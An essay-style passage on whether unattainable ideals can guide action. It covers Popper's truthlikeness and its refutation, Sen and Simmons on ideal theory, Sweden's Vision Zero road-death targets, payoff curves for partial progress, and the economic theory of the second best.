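McConnell objects that such people are really pursuing the side effects, and that the commander who thinks the battle is hopeless just wants to look as if he were trying to win it. This seems right about the commander, but less so about the police chief. A chief whose real goal was to deal with 90% of corrupt officers could close the remaining files once he had done so. One who aims at 100% has a reason to open the next file, however many he has closed. Rescher's examples don't settle the empirical question of whether he ends up with less corruption than a chief who aims at 95%.

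Rescher also claims that, for the person pursuing a goal, it makes no practical difference whether the chance of success is tiny or zero. McConnell doubts this, with good reason. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth ten million pounds is worth ten pounds on average, while a zero chance is worth nothing.

Ideals can also do damage if people pursue one without regard to the rest. Rescher imagines a perfectly safe car with a top speed of 1.75 miles per hour. Car designers, like Kant's two kinds of naturalist, need more than one ideal so that each limits the others.

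### Can one false theory be closer to the truth than another?

Truth is a good test case for these claims. Scientists have had to replace many of their best theories, so truth can help them choose between theories only if it can help them choose between false ones. Laudan thought nobody could tell whether a new theory was closer to the truth, but Karl Popper thought truth could guide scientists even if they never knew they had found it.

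Healy's *On Popper on Truth* describes how Popper avoided the concept of truth in 1934, when he believed that the logic of testing could do without it. He later decided that he needed it to explain why science is more than a set of useful tools for making predictions. He compared truth to a mountain peak in the clouds. A climber may be unable to tell whether he has reached the summit, but if he runs into an overhanging wall, he knows he hasn't. A failed prediction similarly shows scientists that they haven't reached the truth.

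But a climber who meets a wall learns only that he is not at the top. Popper also wanted to say that scientists had moved closer to the truth. In a passage quoted in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016), he says that we sometimes have reason to conjecture that Einstein's theory of gravity is false but a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. He wanted to be able to say such things "with a good conscience", so he needed to explain what "closer to the truth" means.

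The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out his definition. Take a theory A together with everything that follows from it, and sort these consequences into the true ones, A_T, and the false ones, A_F. Do the same for a rival theory B. Then A is closer to the truth than B if

B_T ⊆ A_T and A_F ⊆ B_F,

and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not identical. In other words, A must have all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and it must be strictly better in at least one of these respects.

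In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A was "cold, rainy and windy", with one mistake, and forecast B was "cold, dry and still", with three. Intuitively, A is closer to the truth.

A implies "it is rainy", which is true and does not follow from B. But A also implies that it is cold, so it implies "it is cold and rainy", which is false and does not follow from B either. Under the definition, A may not have a false consequence that B lacks.

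A also cannot count as closer to the truth than B by avoiding one of B's falsehoods, such as "it is still". B implies that it is still, so B also implies "either it is not cold or it is still". This second statement is true, because the weather is not cold, but it does not follow from A, which implies that it is cold and windy. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition does not allow.

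Oddie and Cevolani (2022) show in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* that the same argument works for any two false theories. Let f be any false consequence of A.

1. If A has a true consequence a that B lacks, then "a and f" is a false consequence of A that B lacks.
2. If B has a false consequence g that A lacks, then "not f, or g" is a true consequence of B that A lacks.

Every advantage of A over B therefore comes with a disadvantage, so A never meets both of Popper's conditions. Counting the consequences doesn't help either. With three weather conditions, each forecast has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, if we count equivalent statements once.

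Popper gave up the definition, but in remarks reproduced in *Popper on verisimilitude* (2013), he called the view that his theory is weaker without it "completely baseless". He is right that scientists can go on testing theories and rejecting the ones that fail. But without some account of closeness to the truth, he can no longer explain why a series of false theories should count as progress towards it.

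### What later measures repair

Ignoring the false consequences and counting a theory as closer to the truth if it has more true ones doesn't solve the problem, because anyone could then improve a false theory by adding nonsense. For example, the Sun has eight planets, but "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because it has all the same true consequences and some extra ones.

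Other philosophers count only a theory's relevant consequences, which excludes contrived ones like "either it is not cold or it is still". This gives sensible results in many simple cases. In its basic form, though, this approach never ranks a false theory as closer to the truth than a true one, even if the true one is as uninformative as "it will rain or it won't".

A third approach, which Tichý and Risto Hilpinen proposed separately in the 1970s, starts from how much one possible state of the world resembles another. In the weather example we can count mistakes, so "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1 from the truth and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3. If a statement leaves several possibilities open, we can average their distances. "Hot and rainy" leaves the wind open, so it gets the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5. "It will rain or it won't" leaves all eight possibilities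 open and gets 1.5. The false forecast "hot, rainy and still" gets 1, so it correctly counts as closer to the truth than the empty statement.

Some reject the average because it can place a true statement farther from the truth than a weaker one. "Hot or dry" says more than "hot or dry or windy", and both are true, but their average distances from the truth are 1.5 and about 1.43. Popper and his followers think that a true statement should never be farther from the truth because it says more. Ilkka Niiniluoto's alternative, which combines the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances, respects this principle. But it places "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although "still" is false. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proves that one cannot simply combine the strictest demands of the three approaches.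 Adding the demands of the content or consequence approach to a strong version of the likeness approach brings back Popper's problem.

Miller raised a deeper difficulty, which is that the number of mistakes depends on the words we use. He defined "minnesotan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "arizonan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is windy. We can describe any day in terms of hot, minnesotan and arizonan just as completely as in terms of hot, rainy and windy. Today is all five of these things. But the forecasts change places:

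| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the old words, even though the new ones look artificial. People who grew up with "minnesotan" could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan". One reply is that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities, but then people with different concepts may be unable to compare their theories at all. A better reply is that some properties matter more in nature. Rain wets the ground and fills rivers, whereas cold, dry weather and hot, rainy weather have little in common, although both are minnesotan. This reply makes closeness to the truth depend on which properties are important, and a young science may be wrong about that.

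Healy goes too far in objecting that a measure of closeness to the truth is useless unless we already know the truth. Suppose a meteorologist's only instrument is a rain gauge, and she finds that it has rained. She then knows that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", at least in the ordinary vocabulary. The forecasts differ only about rain, so the second has one more mistake whatever the temperature and wind. Similarly, astronomers comparing Newton and Einstein on the orbit of Mercury could tell which theory did better on that question without an overall measure of closeness and without knowing the whole truth about gravity.

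Such judgements can go wrong, because a true discovery may lead people away from the truth. An astronomer who believes that the Sun has either 9 or 20 planets may learn, correctly, that the number is even. She will then conclude that there are 20, which is further from the true number, 8, than her earlier belief was.

So truth can guide scientists in all the ways that Kant's single system can, even though philosophers have not agreed on how to measure the distance to it. Claims that science as a whole is getting closer to the truth need more care, because they do depend on such a measure.

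### Do we need to know what is best?

The meteorologist ranked two forecasts with a rain gauge, without knowing everything about the weather. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a similar point against ideals in politics. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he observes that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world. Similarly, people who would never agree about the perfect society can agree that slavery is wrong. Knowing what is best may not help either, since someone who is sure that the Mona Lisa is the best painting ever made still has to decide whether she prefers a Picasso to a Dalí. Sen concludes that a theory of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which of two societies is more just.

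Sen's mountain example favours his argument because we measure height in metres, not by resemblance to Everest. Closeness to the truth is different, since a mistake is a difference from the truth. But even there, a small part of the truth was enough to rank two forecasts. Sen seems to be right that people rarely need a full picture of the ideal to choose between two available options.

However, somebody has to think of the options before anyone can compare them. Astronomers who only compared existing tables of planetary positions would have had no reason to look for gravitation. Sen could reply that reformers usually get their ideas from particular injustices. Often they do, as with the campaigners against the slave trade, who did not begin with a plan for the perfect society.

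The political philosopher John Simmons gives a different reply in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He points out that a society which always takes the more just of two available options may end up on a minor peak, where it must become less just before it can become more just. If perfect justice is the long-run goal, we should judge a reform by whether it lies on a path to that goal. Simmons argues that this requires knowing which peak is the highest.

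The history of astronomy gives his argument some support. The system Copernicus published in 1543 did not predict the positions of the planets much better than Ptolemy's did, so accuracy alone gave astronomers little reason to switch. But Copernicus could work out the order of the planets and their relative distances from the Sun within a single system, which Ptolemy could not. Astronomers who cared about unity therefore had a reason to choose the Copernican system, which Kepler and Newton later built on.

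We know this only with hindsight, though, because nobody in 1543 could be sure where either path led. Simmons's argument is also weaker if the highest peak is out of reach. A climber who will never get to the summit needs to know how high each route can take her, and a route that heads straight for the summit may end at a cliff halfway up. She needs to see beyond the next step, as Simmons says, but for that she needs a map of the slopes she can climb.

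### A standard is not a plan

Sen and Simmons disagree about whether an ideal helps people choose what to do. Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, argues that a theory of justice can be correct even if it doesn't help them choose. When critics object that people will never behave as such a theory requires, he suggests the answer "I never said they would."

Estlund's argument begins with the difference between what people can't do and what they are unlikely to do. He says he will almost certainly never dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it. In the same way, officials could stop giving jobs to their relatives, even if everyone knows that some of them won't. Their failure is a fault in the officials and gives us no reason to think nepotism is fair.

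It would be a mistake to reject a standard because people are unlikely to meet it. But anyone choosing a practical goal should consider the chance of success, because a failed attempt can be wasteful or even disastrous. Estlund concludes that a sound standard of justice need not be a sensible practical goal.

He borrows an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter to show how the two fit together. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to review a manuscript, but he knows that if he accepts the job he will put it off and probably never finish. He ought to accept and write the review, but given that he won't write it, he ought to decline so that somebody else can. Both judgements are correct, and the second does not excuse him from his duty to write the review.

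Estlund's main argument covers standards that people could meet but won't. He grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. Complete knowledge is probably beyond scientists, so they do nothing wrong when they fall short of it. But he also points out that "society would be better like this" can be true even if there is nothing sensible to do about it. Similarly, a page without errors can be a proofreader's standard even if she never produces one.

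The standard doesn't determine what she should do about the remaining errors. It may even be a mistake to carry out only part of what an ideal requires, which economists call the problem of the second best. For example, a surgeon ought to open up the patient, repair the damage and sew him up again, but she ought not to make the cut if she isn't going to sew him up.

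## Tests of a rational goal, and Sweden's aim of zero road deaths

An ideal can be a sound standard but a bad goal, so people need a way to tell whether to adopt one as a goal. Edvardsson and Hansson start from the idea that people usually set a goal because they want something and expect that setting the goal will help them get it. They call a goal achievement-inducing if setting it does help, and rational if it helps enough. Their account leaves out goals that people set for other reasons, such as when a government promises to protect wildlife only to impress its trading partners.

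### What it takes for a goal to help

Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, turns this idea into a formula. A goal G is achievement-inducing for a person S just in case

P(S attains G | S sets G) > P(S attains G).

In other words, S must be more likely to attain G if she makes it her goal than if she doesn't. Someone who resolves to become rich may focus more on money and end up richer. But we have to read the formula as counting only the increase in probability that the resolution causes. People who set out to run a marathon are more likely than others to finish one, partly because they were fitter to begin with.

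If G is impossible, both probabilities are zero, and zero is not greater than zero. The formula therefore makes every unattainable goal irrational, however much good people do in pursuing it. Olsson thinks this begs the question against goals like world peace, and he repairs the formula by replacing "attains" with "at least approaches":

P(S at least approaches G | S sets G) > P(S at least approaches G).

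A reformer who will never see a perfectly just society can now pass the test, as long as aiming for one makes her more likely to get partway there.

The repair does not go quite far enough. Suppose road deaths in a country are already falling every year. The country is then almost certain to get closer to zero deaths whether or not its parliament adopts that goal, so adopting it can hardly raise the probability, even if it saves hundreds of lives. It is better to ask how close the country gets. If D is the number of deaths, the goal helps if

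E(D | goal set) < E(D | goal not set),

where E stands for the expected number.

No version of the formula can show whether a goal is worth having. Olsson points out that the goal of raising your hand passes easily. He uses the test only to choose between goals that are otherwise equally attractive.

According to Edvardsson and Hansson, a goal is achievement-inducing if it is precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. Precision and evaluability concern what the agent can know, and being motivating concerns what she wants to do.

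A goal can be more or less precise. "Fewer people should die on the roads" gives a direction. "Nobody should die on the roads" also specifies how far to go, and "nobody should die on the roads after 2050" adds a date.

Olsson illustrates evaluability with a traveller who wants to be in Geneva by the end of the day. She must be able to recognise the city when she gets there, but on the way she needs to know whether she is heading in the right direction and how far she has left to go. Only knowledge of direction and distance is useful for an unattainable goal, because nobody will reach it.

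Approachability has three dimensions: closeness (how near to the goal the agent can get), certainty (how sure she can be of getting that near) and cost (what it will take). Two goals may be equally unattainable and still differ greatly in all three.

Motivation varies in strength and in how long it lasts. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people with specific and difficult goals usually do better than people told only to do their best. People who are still learning a task are an exception. A demanding target can distract them from looking for a good method, so they do better with a goal about what to learn.

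### A vision with measurable steps

These properties can conflict. In one of Edvardsson and Hansson's examples, a team could aim to win 12 of its 20 games by at least two goals and 3 more by at least one, and never to lose by more than one. Or it could aim to beat all its opponents easily. Olsson thinks the second goal is more rational, although it gives less guidance, because it will motivate the players more. He gives no evidence that it will, and the enthusiasm may not last, since the team fails to meet this goal as soon as it loses a game.

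The usual remedy is to set both a visionary goal to inspire people and more exact goals to guide them. In *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2009) adds that exact sub-goals can also motivate people, because they make a remote goal feel more real and so make people less likely to put it off.

But a sub-goal can be precise and measurable and still be useless. Edvardsson Björnberg imagines a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It decides to raise the percentage of sex crimes it solves by removing from its list every case still unsolved after three weeks. The percentage goes up, but the police solve no more crimes than before. Sub-goals must therefore be relevant, meaning that meeting them brings people closer to the main goal. Together, they must also cover the most important parts of that goal. About half of the people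 who die on the world's roads are pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users, yet few road safety targets are about them. A government could meet many targets for safer cars and still neglect these people. Nanda's team runs the same risk when it chooses proxy tasks.

### Sweden's record since 1997

The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero in October 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic.

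The policy also changed how Swedish officials thought about safety. They had mostly blamed drivers for accidents and tried to make them behave better. Under Vision Zero, they assumed that drivers will always make mistakes, and gave the people who design roads and vehicles the main responsibility for making those mistakes survivable. For example, roundabouts tend to have more crashes than junctions with traffic lights, but far fewer people die because the cars are moving more slowly. An engineer who wants to reduce deaths should therefore choose a roundabout, even if it leads to more crashes.

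In 1998 the government added an interim target of halving deaths from about 540 a year to at most 270 in 2007. SIKA, the agency then responsible for the statistics, recorded 531 deaths in 1998 (*Road traffic accidents 98*) and 580 in 1999 (*Road traffic injuries 1999*, 2000). SIKA (2009) reported 397 deaths in 2008, 74 fewer than the year before. That means 471 people died in 2007, 201 more than the target allowed.

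The failure had a useful result. Mattsson recounts in *The importance of cycling safety strategies and setting targets* that the government ordered an evaluation to find out what had gone wrong. This led to a new system in which the authorities review progress every spring. They count deaths and injuries, and also track things that people can change more directly, such as helmet use. In 2023, 47% of the cyclists they observed wore a helmet, and the target for 2030 is 80%.

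The next interim target was at most 220 deaths in 2020, about half the 2006–2008 average of 438. Trafikanalys, the agency that had taken over the statistics, calculated in *Vägtrafikskador 2013* (2014) that a fall of just under 4% a year would be enough. Deaths had fallen by 6.5% a year over the previous decade, so Sweden seemed likely to meet the target early. But deaths stayed about the same for four years and then jumped to 324 in 2018.

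| Year | Deaths | Year | Deaths | Year | Deaths | Year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 531 | 2009 | 358 | 2016 | 270 | 2021 | 210 |
| 1999 | 580 | 2010 | 266 | 2017 | 252 | 2022 | 227 |
| 2005 | 440 | 2012 | 285 | 2018 | 324 | 2023 | 229 |
| 2007 | 471 | 2013 | 260 | 2019 | 221 | 2024 | 213 |
| 2008 | 397 | 2015 | 259 | 2020 | 204 | 2025 | 203 |

Sweden still met the target, with 204 deaths in 2020, but that was the first year of the pandemic, and the counting method had changed. The average of 438 included suicides, which the official figures have left out since 2010. There were 17 suicides in 2010, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2010* (2011), and 28 in 2013. Adding even 17 to the 2020 total gives 221, one more than the target allowed.

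The current target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, another 50% reduction, this time from the 2017–2019 average (Sternlund, *Målanalys och scenarier för 2030*). The latest official figure is 203 deaths in 2025, the lowest since the Second World War (Trafikanalys, *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, 2026). Even so, Trafikanalys concluded in *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026) that Sweden is unlikely to meet the target at its recent pace. Deaths fell by about 1.4% a year between 2019 and 2025, and would now have to fall by about 8% a year to meet it.

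Annual road deaths in Sweden have fallen by roughly 60% since the country adopted Vision Zero. It is much harder to say how much of that decline the goal caused. Deaths had been falling in all the Nordic countries since the 1960s, and Sweden's roads have long been among the safest in Europe. The formula requires a comparison with a Sweden that never adopted the goal, which nobody can observe.

### Is zero an irrational goal?

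For a 2005 study, Roos and Nyberg interviewed 20 Swedish municipal politicians about road safety. Most thought Vision Zero was important but unrealistic. A few saw no point in a vision that nobody could achieve, while others considered it the only morally defensible goal.

Edvardsson Björnberg cautiously defends utopian goals against four objections: that they are too imprecise to guide action, too far-reaching to guide it, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. By "utopian" she means unattainable, a narrower use of the word than Laudan's.

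The charge of imprecision is partly true of Vision Zero. *Rational policy goals* (Rosencrantz 2006) tested the policy against each of Edvardsson and Hansson's criteria and found it clear about which direction to go and how far. But it has no deadline, so it can never be too late to achieve it. If Sweden misses an interim target, the government can replace it with an easier one without contradicting the vision. Rosencrantz also found that progress is hard to evaluate, because the goal includes no rule for weighing deaths against serious injuries. Deaths had fallen since 1997, but serious injuries had not. More exact sub-goals would easily fix both faults, although a government may be reluctant to announce how many serious injuries it considers as bad as one death.

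The objection that zero is too far-reaching assumes that a goal is either realistic or not. Morgan, an Australian critic, argued in 2018 that 25% to 30% of fatal and serious crashes would probably remain even with widespread automatic braking and lower speed limits in towns. Morgan cited no publications with the details, so the figure is hard to check. If it is right, Australians could prevent at least 70% of these crashes, which would make the goal unattainable but very approachable.

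A single county can go a year without road deaths, as the Swedish island county of Gotland did in 2025. This is weak evidence that Gotland's roads are safe, because over the past ten years it has had one of the highest road death rates in Sweden for its population. If a county averages two deaths a year and they occur independently, it will have a year without any about one time in seven (e⁻² ≈ 0.14) by luck alone. Practical limits of money, technology and human attention keep the whole country from reaching zero, but people can push such limits back.

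Rosencrantz considered approachability the goal's smallest problem, but he was much less sure that the goal could motivate people. He noted that a goal very far from what people are achieving may stop motivating them, and he left open whether this was true of Vision Zero. He nevertheless concluded that the goal apparently satisfied all four criteria, "at least minimally", and was therefore rational. That conclusion goes further than his argument, since he had not settled whether the goal motivates people.

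In *Vision Zero*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) reached the same verdict when the first interim target was due. They describe their criteria as independently developed, but two of the three had written them, so the assessment is not an outside check on the criteria. It is still a reply to the claim that the goal is irrational simply because nobody can achieve it. A list of criteria cannot settle whether the goal helps, which is an empirical question.

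### Do ambitious targets save lives?

Some critics think that zero goals discourage the people who have to work towards them. Long, writing about mining and construction in 2012, argued that unachievable goals lead to frustration and cynicism, and prepare workers for failure. Psychologists have found some support for this kind of worry. People try harder as a goal gets more difficult, but only up to a point, after which they may give up.

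The best evidence from road safety comes from two studies of numerical targets. In 1993 Rune Elvik compared Norwegian counties over two periods, 1982–1985 and 1986–1989. Some counties had set numerical safety targets, and others had only described their aims in words. Elvik found that accidents per kilometre driven fell more in the counties with numerical targets, and fell most in those with highly ambitious ones.

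Wong and colleagues (2006) compared road deaths in 14 countries before and after they adopted numerical targets between 1981 and 1999. Overall, deaths fell significantly afterwards. Wong and colleagues suggested that targets make people more concerned about safety and encourage politicians to plan and pay for it.

Both results fit the idea that ambitious goals help, but neither proves it. The counties and countries chose their own targets, so they may resemble the marathon runners who were fit to begin with. A county that cares a lot about safety is more likely both to set an ambitious target and to build safer roads without one. Some may have set targets after an unusually bad few years, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. If a target led a government to pass a seat-belt law, the target deserves credit for the lives saved, but a before-and-after comparison cannot easily distinguish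 such laws from those the government would have passed without the target.

The studies provide even less evidence about a target of zero. Elvik's data end eight years before Sweden adopted Vision Zero, and Wong's end only two years after. If effort rises with a target's difficulty and then collapses, the success of ambitious but reachable targets isn't evidence about unreachable ones. To find out what a goal of zero adds, researchers would need to compare similar places that had the same interim targets, when only some of the places also had a long-term goal of zero.

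In *The Vision Zero Handbook*, Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) reply to critics that experience has repeatedly shown the approach to work. They add that the goal has effects only when people apply it systematically. This is sensible, but it makes the results harder to attribute to the choice of zero. A government could build roundabouts, install seat-belt reminders and investigate every fatal crash while aiming only to halve deaths. The case for zero is probably strongest once a government has met a target such as 220 deaths, because a government that regards every death as a failure then has a reason to go on, like Rescher's police chief.

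### Costs and abuses

Elvik also made the most serious argument that Vision Zero could be self-defeating. In 1999 he warned that eliminating one cause of death might cost so much that more people would die of others. Part of his reasoning was that richer people tend to live longer, so a policy that lowers incomes may shorten lives. Defenders of Vision Zero answer that nobody knows how many deaths a given loss of income causes, and that money spent on safety becomes somebody else's income.

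This answer weakens Elvik's calculation but not his basic point. If a hospital could save ten people for the price of preventing one road death, the money should go to the hospital, whatever the link between income and health. Claes Tingvall, who helped to create Vision Zero, wrote in 1997 that road authorities must always take an opportunity to save lives unless a cheaper measure would do as much for safety. Elvik's objection works against that rule, but not against the goal itself. The goal has no deadline, which would be a fault in a plan but is an advantage here because it leaves a government free to spend money elsewhere first.

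People can also use a noble goal to excuse bad means. Rosencrantz mentions the worry that officials would cite Vision Zero to justify more surveillance of drivers, and replies that the goal doesn't imply this. But something similar has happened in New York, which adopted Vision Zero in 2014. According to Lee (2018), the city's police used the policy to justify targeting immigrant delivery workers on electric bikes, and confiscated more than 900 of the bikes in 2017, without credible evidence that these riders were causing serious injuries. A policy aimed at deaths and serious injuries gave the police no good reason to do this, but people find it harder to object to a measure when its supporters can accuse them of accepting deaths. Anyone who adopts such a goal should expect some people to exploit that.

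### When to change a goal

Goals are useful partly because people don't keep reconsidering them. A road authority can't plan a ten-year building programme around a target that changes every year, and other organisations can't coordinate with the authority if its target keeps changing. For this reason, Edvardsson Björnberg's later work on revising goals starts from the view that a goal should normally be kept, and she examines what would justify changing it.

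She distinguishes two kinds of reason for changing a goal, those about whether people can achieve it and those about whether it is still worth achieving. The Dutch government had the first kind when road deaths fell unusually fast, and it made its targets stricter. A person who no longer wants to be a lawyer has the second kind of reason to give up law school. Neither kind is decisive, because practical, moral and symbolic considerations may count against a change. For example, if the Swedish parliament changed its goal from zero road deaths to 50 a year, many people would conclude that it now found 50 deaths a year acceptable.

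Elvik warned against adjusting targets too often in response to recent accident figures, because the target may then drift until it equals the current number of deaths. Managers have a motive to let this happen if they expect a harder target after a good year. Researchers who studied targets in the English health service found that managers sometimes held back for this reason.

Sweden will soon have to decide what to do about its target for 2030. If the authorities still expect more than 133 deaths that year, they have a reason to change the number or the date, though they may prefer to keep both and explain the failure, as they did after 2007. Missing the target would not by itself be a reason to give up the aim of zero deaths, which never had a date. A better reason would be evidence that further measures had stopped reducing deaths, or that saving each life on the roads now led to several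 deaths elsewhere.

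## When coming closer to an ideal is worth anything

Every life Sweden saves on its roads is worth saving, even if the country never reaches zero deaths. But partial progress towards some aims is useless or even harmful. Three-quarters of a bridge is no use to a driver, and a driver who mistakes it for a whole bridge is worse off than if nobody had built it. Edvardsson and Hansson's criteria for goals cover whether people can get closer to an aim, but not how much getting closer is worth.

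### Payoff curves

A payoff curve shows how much each level of progress toward an aim is worth. Let x be the share of the ideal that people achieve, from 0 to 1, and let V(x) be its value, on a scale where doing nothing is worth 0 and the whole ideal is worth 1. Suppose they can achieve at most 70% of the ideal.

A government that wants to vaccinate everybody will never manage it, because some people refuse and others are too ill. The value of vaccinating 70% of people depends on whom the vaccine protects. If it protects only the people who receive it, as a tetanus vaccine does, vaccinating 70% gives 70% of the benefit of vaccinating everybody. For such a vaccine, V(x) = x, where x is the fraction of people vaccinated and V(x) is the fraction of the full benefit.

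The government may also want to stop measles from spreading, to protect babies who are too young for the vaccine. Measles is so infectious that about 95% of people must be vaccinated to stop it. If stopping the spread were all that mattered, V(x) would be 0 below that level, and a campaign that reached 70% would be worth nothing.

Vaccinating only some children against rubella can be worse than vaccinating none. The disease is usually mild in children, but it can severely harm a baby whose mother catches it early in pregnancy. Partial vaccination slows the spread of the virus, so people who missed the vaccine tend to catch it later in life, when some of them are pregnant. In Greece, fewer than half of children received the vaccine in the 1980s, and an epidemic in 1993 left more babies with birth defects from rubella than the country had seen in decades.

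A simple curve with this shape is V(x) = 4x² − 3x, which is −0.56 at 35%, −0.14 at 70%, and positive only above 75%. Doctors who raise coverage from 35% to 70% make real progress, but people are still worse off than if nobody had started.

Other aims yield most of their value early. A person learning a language will never know every word, but the few thousand most common ones are enough for most conversations. The curve V(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² has this shape.

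| Share of the ideal achieved | Early gains | Proportional | Threshold at 95% | Worse before better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Partial success can also do harm by misleading people. A map that shows 70% of the mines in a field is useful to a villager who knows it is incomplete, but a villager who thinks it shows them all may walk where he otherwise wouldn't. A warning printed on the map would remove most of this danger, whereas no warning would have changed how rubella spreads. Partial explanations of AI models can also give people false confidence.

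People can sometimes change the curve by dividing up the aim. Suppose a country consists of ten equal islands with little travel between them, and has enough measles vaccine for 70% of its people. If it shares the vaccine out evenly, measles will keep spreading on every island. If it vaccinates 95% of the people on seven islands, it stops the disease there and uses slightly less vaccine, though people on the other three may object. This works only if the problem is a shortage of vaccine. If 30% of the people on every island refuse it, no way of sharing it out will stop the disease on any of them.

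### Cost and the next best use of the effort

An attempt that yields something may still be a mistake, because it uses up effort that people could have spent on something else. If C is the cost of the attempt and A is what the best alternative would yield after its own costs, the attempt is worth making only if

V(x) − C > A.

Suppose C is 0.2, A is 0.4, and the attempt reaches 70%. On the proportional curve, the attempt is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is more than the alternative, but it would not be worthwhile if the alternative were worth 0.6. On the threshold curve, the attempt loses 0.2, and people also miss out on the 0.4 from the alternative. On the curve with early gains, the attempt is worth 0.71, but going from 70% to 90% would add only 0.08, so there is little reason to continue much further even if that becomes possible.

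All this assumes that people know they cannot get beyond 70%. Often they only suspect it, like the gardener with her bindweed. Let p be the chance that complete success is possible, and suppose for simplicity that it would take no more effort. On the proportional curve, the attempt is then worth 0.5 + 0.3p, which is better than the alternative's 0.4 even if p is zero. On the threshold curve it is worth p − 0.2, which is better only if p is above 0.6. Two people who disagree about whether an aim is attainable may therefore still agree to pursue it if value is proportional, but on the threshold curve the choice depends almost entirely on which of them is right.

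### The theory of the second best

A single percentage often describes poorly how close people are to an ideal, because most ideals consist of several conditions that may interact. Economists have studied this problem since Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1973; first published 1956). Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, quotes Lipsey's recollection of how the theory began. Lipsey told his colleague Lancaster one morning that economists writing about trade kept discovering "the same theorem in all sorts of different guises", and he says Lancaster had a general proof by the end of the afternoon.

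Suppose one company makes all of a country's cement and pays nothing for the damage its smoke does. Ideally, cement makers would have to pay for their pollution and compete with one another. The numbers below show how good each combination is for the country.

| | One company | Competing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Polluters pay | 7 | 10 |
| Polluters do not pay | 6 | 3 |

A monopoly keeps the price of cement high by selling less than competing companies would, so it also makes less smoke. If the government breaks it up without making polluters pay, cement gets cheaper, companies make more cement and more smoke, and the country goes from 6 to 3. The country is worse off even though it now meets one of the two conditions instead of neither. A government that can't make polluters pay should leave the monopoly alone.

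The trouble arises because the effect of competition depends on whether polluters pay. It adds 3 when they do and subtracts 3 when they don't. If it added 3 in both cases, competition alone would be worth 9, and the government could introduce it without worrying about the smoke.

The government might still break up the monopoly first if it had reason to hope that a pollution charge would follow. If the chance of that is p, and we ignore the pollution in the meantime, the expected value is 10p + 3(1 − p), which is more than 6 if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Simmons's point that a society may have to become less just before it can become more just is sound if the odds are good enough, but not if the second step is known to be impossible. The political scientist Wiens and two co-authors note that the opposite policy also carries a risk, since steady small improvements can make an ideal harder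 to reach.

The cement example has only four possible outcomes, whereas Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is about quantities that people can change gradually, such as prices and taxes. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that being able to change them gradually makes the theorem surprising. When small changes have small effects, getting as close as possible to the ideal looks safest.

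*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens, 2015) describes an economy that produces only apples, bananas and coconuts. A pound of apples costs $3 to grow, a pound of bananas $1 and a coconut $1.50. Ideally each would sell for what it costs to grow, but a monopoly charges $3 for coconuts, so people buy too few of them. The government could correct this by taxing apples and bananas until they sold for $6 and $2, then giving the tax money back. Every fruit would then sell for twice what it costs to grow, and people would again buy the right mix, even though all three prices would now be wrong instead of one.

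Usually a government can't adjust every other price. Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives an example with three goods. One carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, another is untaxed, and the government can choose the tax on the third. The ideal rule is to have no such taxes. Given the first tax, however, the best tax on the third good is 4.8%, and any tax below 9.8% is better than none. Following the ideal rule by abolishing the tax on the third good therefore makes people worse off if that tax was 5%, but better off if it was 15%.

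### When the warning applies

Lipsey and Lancaster originally wrote that if one of the ideal conditions cannot be met, the best achievable result requires departing from all the others. As Wiens notes, they proved only that keeping to the others is not necessarily best. If the conditions are separable, which roughly means that they don't interact, keeping to the others is still best.

Wiens also thinks that political philosophers apply the theorem too widely, as if any obstacle to an ideal were enough. He imagines a way of judging societies by multiplying their levels of equality (e), freedom (f) and security (s), each between 0 and 1, when nobody can have all three in full:

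V = e × f × s, where f + e²s² = 1.

In Wiens's ideal society, freedom (f) is about 0.67, and equality and security are each about 0.76. If equality and security become harder to achieve, the best society has less of both. If equality can't exceed 0.6, the best society has more security instead, about 0.96. These adjustments are unsurprising, but according to Wiens, surprising ones arise when something upsets the ideal balance between two of the values. If a society has to have too much freedom relative to its security, it should also give up the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even if it could keep that balance.

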